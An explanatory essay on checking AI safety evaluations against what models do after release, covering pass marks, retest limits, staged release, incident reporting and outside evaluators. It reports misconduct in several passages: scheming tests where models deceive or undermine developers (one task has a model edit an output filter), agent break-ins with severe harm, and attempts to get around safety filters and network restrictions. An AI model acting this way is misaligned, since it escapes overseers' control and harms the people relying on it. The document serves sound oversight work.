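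The precursor tests covered two skills: reasoning about oneself and keeping track of what somebody else knows. In one self-reasoning task, a model had to send an email containing a word that a filter kept removing, so it had to notice that something was altering its output and then edit the filter. In a task testing the other skill, a model had to order supplies for a party without revealing the baby's sex to the parent. In the scheming tests, a model received a goal, learned that its developers or users wanted something else, and had an opportunity to deceive or undermine them.

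Apollo Research ran each of 22 models 100 times on every test. Precursor scores weakly to moderately predicted scheming scores. The easy versions of the precursor tests, which gave the models plenty of hints, were somewhat useful. The hard versions were useless or misleading, because many capable models scored zero. These hard versions tended to depend on one unusual insight, such as suspecting a filter, and a model could lack that insight but still be able to scheme.

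The researchers also tried many pairs of thresholds to see whether a model would reach the scheming threshold without first reaching the precursor one. Some pairs produced few such misses, but often for trivial reasons. Apollo Research judged the error rates unacceptable for high-risk decisions and recommended testing for the dangerous ability directly where possible.

The analysis is informal and covers only 22 models. Scheming scores, for example, had a correlation of 0.41 with the models' general capability, but with so few models the true figure could be anywhere from about zero to 0.7. The scheming tests also mix what a model can do with what it is inclined to do, and a test of skill alone can't predict inclination very well.

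This finding is about whether one test predicts another, and the same organisation designed both and ran them under similar conditions. It doesn't show how well either test predicts what models do for users. It does weaken the premise that testers will see a milder form of a danger before the danger itself, a premise Barnett and Thiergart also doubted.

### What difficult tests are for

Designers of stress tests can object that the tests were never meant to forecast how often failures happen. Car makers run crash tests to find out whether passengers would survive, and these tests don't measure how often drivers crash. OpenAI makes the same point about its difficult prompts, where failure rates can be much higher than in real use. GPT-5.4 gave unsafe replies to 21% of the difficult harassment prompts, but the grader flagged only about 0.06% of its replies in real use for harassment, a rate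 about 330 times lower.

The objection is convincing for rare and severe harms. OpenAI estimates that its simulations can't be expected to measure anything that happens less than once in 200,000 messages. Only a stress test is likely to reveal how a model responds to a request that one user in ten million makes, because the testers make that request on purpose. Williams and colleagues agree that developers still need such tests. In a summary of the study, they ask for safety evaluations to be "forecasts with post-release scorecards, not just obstacle courses".

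It is less convincing as a defence of how OpenAI has used its difficult prompts. The company uses them in system cards and launch decisions, and presents the scores as a way to compare one model with another, which they did correctly 54% of the time. The scores may still predict something the study didn't measure separately, such as how often determined attackers succeed. A new model could resist attacks much better than the last one while ordinary users notice no difference.

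Other evidence that benchmarks miss differences between models is uneven. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a study in which error-prone models had benchmark scores similar to those of more reliable ones, so the scores did not predict reliability. It also cites a medical study in which models with strong scores gave some unsafe or ambiguous answers across more than 300,000 real interactions. The medical study is weaker evidence because even a very good model would probably make some mistakes in that many interactions, and the benchmark might still have ranked the models correctly.

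A stress test can also miss the worst case, as Anthropic's audits did before its break-in incidents. The company is adding tests that run for thousands of steps and tests with several agents. It also says that building alignment tests that are representative of how a model behaves in use is an open research problem.

### From misbehaviour to incidents

The number of incidents depends on how many replies the model gives, how often it misbehaves, and how often each kind of misbehaviour leads to harm. The simulation estimates only how often the model misbehaves, so even a perfect estimate would not be enough to predict the number of incidents.

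The harm from each incident varies enormously. Calculator hacking may mislead a user about how the model got a correct sum, while a reply that reinforces somebody's delusions could contribute to a death. One of the 20 tracked categories covers cases where the model's reasoning mentions that it is in a test, which doesn't harm the user.

GPT-5.4 stated made-up facts in 322.3 of every 100,000 replies and reinforced delusional, manic or paranoid beliefs in 5.2. Suppose that one in 100,000 made-up facts causes serious harm, and one in 1,000 of the replies that reinforce such beliefs does. These shares are invented, because nobody has measured the real ones. A billion replies would then lead to about 84 serious incidents, 32 from made-up facts and 52 from reinforced beliefs. If the next model made up facts half as often but reinforced such beliefs twice as often, its combined misbehaviour rate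 would fall by 48%, but its serious incidents would rise to about 120.

The misbehaviour rate also depends on what the grader counts. Williams and colleagues used the same grader before and after release, so if it is consistently too strict, the forecast can match the measurement even though both overstate the problem. People don't always agree on what to count. For *Between Rigor and Reality*, Li, Tang and colleagues (2026) interviewed five developers of safety benchmarks, who described how hard it is to get different raters to agree on what is safe. Five interviews can't show how common this difficulty is, but it affects any misbehaviour rate, including those measured in real use.

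For agents, the first two factors are also hard to separate. In Anthropic's exercise based on its break-ins, Claude Mythos 5 did something severely harmful in 82% of runs, but the exercise used an automated tester that tried to provoke bad behaviour. Anthropic says it doesn't know how often the necessary conditions, such as an impossible task or unclear permission, arise in real use. A rate of 82% would mean about 8,200 harmful runs per million tasks if those conditions arose in one task in a hundred, but less than one if they arose in one task in a million.

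### Evidence from other models and laboratories

OpenAI has continued to use simulation for its own coding agents. Monitoring of real internal use confirmed the warning about GPT-5.6 Sol's overreaching. This is a useful second success, although it covers only OpenAI's staff, not its customers.

No other laboratory seems to have published forecasts like these with a check after release, so it is hard to know how much of the result depends on OpenAI's users, its graders or the similarity of its GPT-5 models. Williams and colleagues caution that their results don't show the method would still work after a sudden jump in what a model can do.

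Anthropic has used a related method for a different purpose. It had newer models continue the transcripts of its break-ins, and they usually chose less aggressive actions than the models involved. Anthropic warns that this may poorly predict how the newer models would behave, because each wrote only one turn after a long series of another model's actions. OpenAI's simulation also adds one reply to a history that an older model helped to write. In OpenAI's early experiments with chat, simulating several turns did not noticeably improve the forecasts. Simulating more turns may matter more for agents, since the runs behind Anthropic's incidents each lasted between 10 and 34 hours.

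Anthropic also monitored Claude Opus 5 in use inside the company. It found attempts to get around safety filters or network restrictions, and rarer attempts to access a service illegitimately, in fewer than 0.01% of the model's outputs. It describes that rate as comparable to Mythos 5's. Yet in the exercise based on the break-ins, Opus 5 did severe harm far less often than Mythos 5. Perhaps staff rarely give the models the kind of impossible task that reveals this difference, or perhaps the monitors and the exercise measure different behaviour. If Anthropic had used the exercise to forecast the internal rate before Opus 5 went into use, the result would have helped to show whether the exercise predicts anything about ordinary work.

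## Setting up a gate that can be checked and corrected

OpenAI could measure the error in its forecasts for GPT-5.4 because it had written them down and kept the same grader. Any developer or regulator can build a gate that allows this, provided they make most of the decisions before release:

| Step | Main choice | Likely mistake |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Name the harm and forecast its rate | What counts as a case, among which users and over what period | Describing the harm so loosely that any result fits |
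| 2. Set the pass mark | How many safe systems to hold back for each unsafe one stopped | Choosing the mark after seeing the score |
| 3. Decide what a fail leads to | Repair, a narrower release or no release, and how many retests | Retesting until something passes |
| 4. Release in stages | How many users at each stage, and what result opens the next | Moving on by date, whatever the record |
| 5. Measure the same quantity | Which real uses to sample, and who grades them | Switching to an easier measure, such as complaints |
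| 6. Retest after changes | Which changes require a new test | Testing only new models |
| 7. Publish the error | How soon, and in how much detail | Publishing only the forecasts that came out well |

### Naming the harm and forecasting its rate

Suppose a company wants to release a chatbot that answers questions about medicines. It could forecast how often the chatbot will recommend a dose above the maximum on the label, which a pharmacist can check. "Unsafe medical advice" would be too vague to forecast because graders would disagree about what it covers. The company might write that, in the first three months, about 20 of every 100,000 answers to American adults will recommend too high a dose, and that the rate will almost certainly be between 10 and 40 per 100,000.

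Without the range, nobody could tell later whether a measured rate of 30 proved the forecast wrong. The company should also record the previous version's measured rate, since OpenAI's forecasts did no better on average than assuming nothing would change.

To use a test score as a forecast, the company has to convert it into an expected rate in real use. If the chatbot recommends too high a dose on 2% of the test questions about doses, and 1% of real questions are about doses, the company should expect 20 such answers per 100,000 questions. Yu and colleagues recommend this kind of conversion. They also want designers to state which risks a benchmark leaves out, and found such a statement for only 72 of the 210 benchmarks they reviewed.

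### Setting the pass mark by its costs

A stricter pass mark stops more unsafe systems but also holds back more safe ones, so the best mark depends on how much each mistake costs. Suppose that 20 of every 100 chatbots like this one are unsafe, and the company is considering three marks. The table gives costs in multiples of one wrong fail, meaning the money and benefits lost by delaying a safe chatbot:

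| Pass mark | Unsafe chatbots passed | Safe chatbots failed | Total cost if a wrong pass costs the same as a wrong fail | If it costs 5 times as much | If it costs 20 times as much |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient | 10 | 4 | 14 | 54 | 204 |
| Middle | 4 | 16 | 20 | 36 | 96 |
| Strict | 1 | 40 | 41 | 45 | 60 |

Moving from the lenient mark to the middle one stops six more unsafe chatbots but fails 12 more safe ones, which is worthwhile if a wrong pass is more than twice as bad as a wrong fail. Moving from the middle mark to the strict one stops only three more unsafe chatbots and fails another 24 safe ones, so a wrong pass would have to be more than eight times as bad. The middle mark is best if the ratio is between two and eight, and people who would never agree on an exact ratio may still agree that it falls in that range.

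The company may not bear all the losses from a wrong pass. Suppose a wrong pass causes five times as much loss as a wrong fail, but customers suffer four fifths of it. A company that counts only its own losses would treat the two mistakes as equally bad and choose the lenient mark, letting through 10 unsafe chatbots instead of four. This is a reason to have somebody else set the mark, or to make the company pay for the harm to customers.

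It is difficult to put a price on the harm. Yu and colleagues found 36 benchmarks that distinguish levels of severity, of which only 14 justify the levels on principled grounds. In one example, they convert failure rates into money and estimate a medium-sized platform's liability at around $10,000 a year. This is only an order-of-magnitude estimate, but it could be enough to choose between pass marks when the acceptable range is wide.

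It is even harder to know how many unsafe chatbots each mark would let through, because nobody has followed enough AI models to find out. The company will therefore set the first pass mark partly by guessing, and can replace those guesses as it measures what happens after release.

### What a fail leads to

A fail can lead to a repair, extra safeguards, a narrower release or no release. The company in the example could release its chatbot but block questions about doses. It should decide in advance how to respond to a fail, because a fail a week before the launch is easy to explain away.

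It also needs a limit on retests. Suppose an unsafe chatbot has a 10% chance of passing on any one try, because the questions and its answers vary. Its chance of failing n independent tries in a row is 0.9ⁿ, so its chance of passing at least once is 1 − 0.9ⁿ:

| Tries allowed | 1 | 3 | 5 | 7 | 10 | 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that the unsafe chatbot passes | 10% | 27% | 41% | 52% | 65% | 88% |

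Unlimited retests also make a pass weaker evidence that a chatbot is safe. If a safe chatbot passes a single try 80% of the time, it is eight times as likely to pass as an unsafe one. If the company can try ten times and report only that the chatbot passed, a safe one is almost certain to pass and an unsafe one has a 65% chance, so the ratio falls to about 1.5. A regulator who initially thought the chatbot equally likely to be safe or unsafe would put the chance that it is unsafe at 11% after a pass on a single try, but at 39% after a pass that allowed ten unreported tries.

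To make it less likely that repeated testing lets an unsafe chatbot through, the company can log every attempt, allow a retest only after a documented change, and use questions the developers haven't seen. If it wants to allow five tries and keep an unsafe chatbot's overall chance of passing at 10%, the test has to be strict enough that the chatbot passes each try only about 2% of the time, which will also make more safe chatbots fail.

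Repeated tests of the same chatbot are seldom fully independent. If a fault appears with nearly any set of questions, retesting raises an unsafe chatbot's chance of passing by less than the table implies. Retesting raises that chance more if the developers train the chatbot on the questions it got wrong.

### What graduated licensing achieved in Queensland

Graduated driver licensing is the best-known precedent for staged release. New drivers first drive under supervision, then alone with restrictions, and finally with a full licence. Queensland already had such a system and tightened it in July 2007. It doubled the minimum learner period to 12 months, required 100 logged hours of supervised practice, and split the provisional licence into two phases. In the first phase, drivers under 25 could carry only one non-family passenger under 21 between 11 p.m. and 5 a.m.

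*Crash effects of the new Queensland Graduated Licensing System* (Newstead and Scully, 2013) compared novice drivers' crash rates before and after the new system began, using drivers aged 25 to 35 to account for other trends. It estimated that the system reduced novices' fatal and serious crashes by 13%, and their fatal crashes by 30%.

Reduced exposure could explain some or all of the 13%. The researchers counted crashes per licensed driver, so a fall in the number of novices can't account for it. *Associations between graduated driver licensing and road trauma reductions* (Senserrick, Boufous and colleagues, 2018) found no significant change in the age of provisional drivers, so a later start doesn't seem to explain it either. But the researchers had no reliable data on how far people drove. If crashes are proportional to distance, a 13% fall in how far novices drove, relative to older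 drivers, would produce the whole effect even if they drove no more safely. The rules also changed around the time of the global economic downturn, which may have left young people with fewer jobs to drive to.

Some evidence suggests that the extra practice helped. *At what stages of licensing do graduated driver licensing systems reduce crashes?*, a 2021 study of Queensland, found the largest declines in the first month of the provisional licence, when crashes usually peak. According to the study, the longer learner period, the supervised hours and the night passenger rule likely contributed. The passenger rule itself reduces exposure, though it targets particularly dangerous trips.

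The 13% also looks less certain with more years of data. Senserrick and colleagues found that novices' fatal and serious crashes fell by 5.4% a year after the change, but that their share of all such crashes in the state followed the same trend as before. Provisional drivers improved by 3.6% a year, only slightly faster than the 2.4% for fully licensed drivers aged 25 to 29. Novices improved relative to everyone else on injury crashes of any severity, by about 3% a year. The new system probably helped, but nobody can say how much of the benefit came from safer driving.

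Releasing an AI model in stages is useful largely because the early stages expose fewer people to its faults. Suppose a fault harms one user in 1,000. If the developer starts with 3,000 users, the fault will harm about three of them on average, with a 95% chance of harming at least one. A release to a million users would harm about 1,000. The smaller release helps only if somebody notices the cases and the developer acts on them before widening access.

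### Utah's AI acne prescriptions

A pilot that began in Utah in October 2026 has stages of this kind. Nolla Health's app asks adults about their skin, scans their faces and can prescribe a topical acne treatment without a visit to a doctor. It chooses only from treatments approved in advance and doesn't cover severe acne.

In Utah's pilot with Nolla, doctors approve every prescription for the first 100 patients before it goes out. For patients 101 to 500, the app prescribes by itself and a doctor reviews each decision afterwards. Doctors then check a weekly sample, according to ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026). ABC News' *Utah medical company announces 'AI-powered prescriptions'* (2026) instead describes a 10% sample each month, plus a review of every case with a side effect or an escalation. Nolla needs 95% agreement with doctors, no serious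 adverse events and written state approval to reach the next stage.

The agreement target is a fairly good test even with 100 patients. Nolla says clinicians already agreed with more than 96% of the app's recommendations. If each patient gets one prescription, an app with a true agreement rate of 96% has about a 79% chance of reaching 95 out of 100, compared with about 6% for an app with a true rate of 90%.

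The target of no serious adverse events is much weaker. By the rule of three, if none of 100 patients has such an event, the true rate could still be as high as 3%. With 500 patients, it could be as high as 0.6%. Topical acne treatments seldom do serious harm, so even a poor app would probably meet this target. Agreement with doctors also doesn't show that the treatment helped the patient, and a doctor who sees the app's suggestion first may be inclined to accept it. Nolla could get better evidence by having doctors choose a treatment before they see the app's choice, and by checking later whether the patients' skin improved.

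In the last stage, a small sample will miss most rare mistakes. If the app issues 1,000 prescriptions a month and one in 1,000 is dangerously wrong, a 10% sample has about a 10% chance of including a dangerous one in a given month. Reviewing every reported side effect should catch more of the mistakes that patients notice.

The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's contract with Nolla, *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026), has several features that a good gate needs. Nolla must follow the safety protocol in its proposal, and any change to that proposal requires written approval signed by all parties. Nolla's terms of service can't disclaim liability for harm from the app's output, so the company bears some of the liability if the app is wrongly passed. Nolla may share de-identified patient data with state-vetted auditors so they can check its figures.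 The agreement lasts 12 months and isn't an endorsement of the app.

It also can't settle questions of federal law. Sara Gerke, a law professor, told ASCO AI in Oncology that states can waive only their own rules, and asked whether the app was a medical device that needed FDA review.

An earlier Utah pilot lets an AI from the company Doctronic renew existing prescriptions. A physician has to check the first 250 renewals in each class of drug before the AI can renew that class by itself, according to *The Chatbot Will See You Now*, a briefing by the law firm Dinsmore. Counting each class separately is sensible, because a good record with one kind of drug is weak evidence about another. Doctronic also grades the AI's disagreements with clinicians by medical risk, so a dangerous disagreement counts more than a trivial one.

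### Measuring the same quantity and publishing the error

After release, the company with the medicines chatbot has to count the same thing it forecast, which is answers that recommend too high a dose. If the true rate is 20 per 100,000, a random sample of 100,000 answers will usually contain between 12 and 29 of them. Pharmacists can't read 100,000 answers, so the company would need an automated grader, with pharmacists checking some of the answers it flags and some of those it doesn't. User complaints would miss too many of these mistakes.

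Suppose the sample contains 45 such answers, which is 2.25 times the forecast and outside its range. The company should find out whether the chatbot answered worse than expected or people asked different questions. If the chatbot still got 2% of dose questions wrong, but dose questions made up 2.25% of the traffic instead of 1%, the test was accurate and the company had misjudged how people would use the product. It should correct its traffic estimate before the next forecast, and may also need to reconsider the release, because users received more bad answers than it had forecast. To check its fails as well as its passes, the company can run rejected versions on recorded conversations, as in deployment simulation.

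A pass should lapse when the system or its use changes. The company can list in advance the changes that end a pass, such as a new model, new standing instructions, new tools, looser safeguards or a large shift in what users ask. It should also retest at fixed intervals in case a change goes unnoticed. A small change may need only a short test of the behaviour it could affect.

The published record should include the forecast and its range, the number of test attempts, the amount of use and the measured rate. Readers can then judge the company's forecasts over time. If a company publishes 20 forecasts with 90% ranges, about 18 of the ranges should contain the real rate. If only 12 do, the company is too confident, and a regulator should widen the company's next ranges.

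Reviewers can publish their own corrections too. METR (2026) reviewed part of Anthropic's February risk report, then released both its original review and an updated one, with an appendix on the differences between them. METR expected Anthropic to revise the public version of the report as well.

### What incident reports have to record

A sample of ordinary use may contain no serious harm at all, so the company also needs reports of incidents. To check a gate against those reports, a researcher has to be able to connect each incident with the test results that applied to it:

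| What to record | Why it is needed |
|---|---|
| Version, instructions, tools and safeguards | To find the relevant test results |
| The event, in the same terms as the forecast | To compare the forecast with the outcome |
| Severity, and whether harm occurred or only nearly did | To weigh incidents instead of only counting them |
| How somebody discovered it | To tell more harm from better detection |
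| Changes since the last test | To separate a wrong result from one that no longer applied |
| Total use of each version, including those with no incidents | To calculate and compare rates |

In *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, Wei and Heim (2026) studied how nine industries, including aviation, nuclear power and healthcare, collect incident reports. They recommend counting near misses, which are far more common than harm. In one hospital study they cite, 82% of reported incidents did no harm and fewer than 1% did major harm. Another estimate is that near misses are up to 300 times as common as harmful events. If that ratio held for AI, a researcher with two serious injuries to study might also have as many as 600 near misses. These would help to validate a gate only if near misses and injuries have similar causes.

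Anonymity encourages people to report but can make it impossible to check test results against the reports. The confidential reporting system that NASA runs for American aviation has received more than two million reports since 1975. NASA removes identifying details, and the FAA mostly can't use the reports to punish anyone. The reports are useful for learning about hazards, but a researcher can't match one to a test result without knowing which pilot or aircraft it concerns. An AI reporting system could protect the person who reports and still record the exact model version.

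Voluntary reporting may also fail to attract companies. Only 23 of about 800 companies joined a similar system for American railways, and Wei and Heim think competition could make AI developers reluctant too. Industries therefore tend to require reports of severe harm and keep voluntary channels for lesser events. Wei and Heim found that few systems try both to punish companies and to learn from them, because companies are less candid when they fear punishment.

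Mandatory reporting depends on clear definitions. Some American states exempted thefts of encrypted data from their reporting rules, and companies didn't report thefts in which the attacker had also taken the key. States that closed this loophole had 13.1% fewer consumer complaints about data breaches. For severe AI incidents, Wei and Heim suggest that companies could send a first notice promptly and complete it after investigating.

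### Access for outside evaluators

A company could still change a forecast after the fact or leave out failed attempts, so someone independent should see the records. OpenAI has supported outside tests of early versions of its models since GPT-4. But testers who see only one version shortly before release can't easily check how many other versions failed or what happened after release.

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* was a pilot assessment of the AI agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI use internally. The companies gave METR broader access, which included their most capable internal models and those models' raw reasoning. The assessment covered a fixed month, so METR didn't have to wait for a release.

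In October 2026, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that it had given six METR staff access similar to an employee's. It compared them to examiners who work inside banks. Anthropic can't veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire in November, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Each organisation works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

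Embedded evaluators could confirm when a company made a forecast, count the failed attempts and check that the grader stayed the same. But a handful of people can't follow every test, and the agreed scope may leave out an important one. Redactions could also remove the usage totals needed to calculate an incident rate, since companies often treat such figures as confidential. Publishing the rate and its margin of error would avoid much of that problem. A long delay before publication would be harder to work around, because the company might have replaced the model by then.

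### Slow stages and sudden catastrophes

Staged release can take longer than a model stays current. Nolla's first two stages together last at least 12 weeks. After about three months, Doctronic was still in its first stage and had no robust evidence of benefits, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*. By comparison, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra less than two months after GPT-5.6. People who would have benefited from a safe system miss those benefits while they wait, and estimates of the harm from wrongly failing a system should include that loss.

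Going slowly doesn't satisfy every critic either. The Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) responds to a letter in which 11 of the 14 members of the state's medical licensing board raised concerns about the Doctronic pilot.

A large developer can shorten the stages by measuring them in usage instead of weeks. If 1% of a chatbot's 700 million weekly users get the new version, the developer could collect 100,000 replies within a day. That is enough to measure common misbehaviour, but harms that take months to appear, such as growing emotional dependence, still need a longer wait.

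The more serious objection is that staged release relies on developers learning from harm, so it can't protect against a harm that is catastrophic the first time. Suppose each user has a one in a million chance of causing a catastrophe with a model. A first stage with 1,000 users would have a 99.9% chance of passing without one. If the developer took that as reassurance and released the model to 100 million people, it should expect about 100 catastrophes.

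If a wrong pass would be a million times as bad as a wrong fail, the developer should release the model only if the chance that it is unsafe is below about one in a million. A first stage of any practical size could not establish that, even if it found no failures. The developer would need other evidence, such as proof that the model lacks the dangerous ability or that several independent safeguards would all have to fail before the model could cause harm.

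A developer can still test those safeguards in the early stages. It can forecast how often skilled attackers will get past one layer of protection, invite them to try, and compare the result with the forecast before anyone gets past all the layers. It should do this while it still controls every copy of the model.
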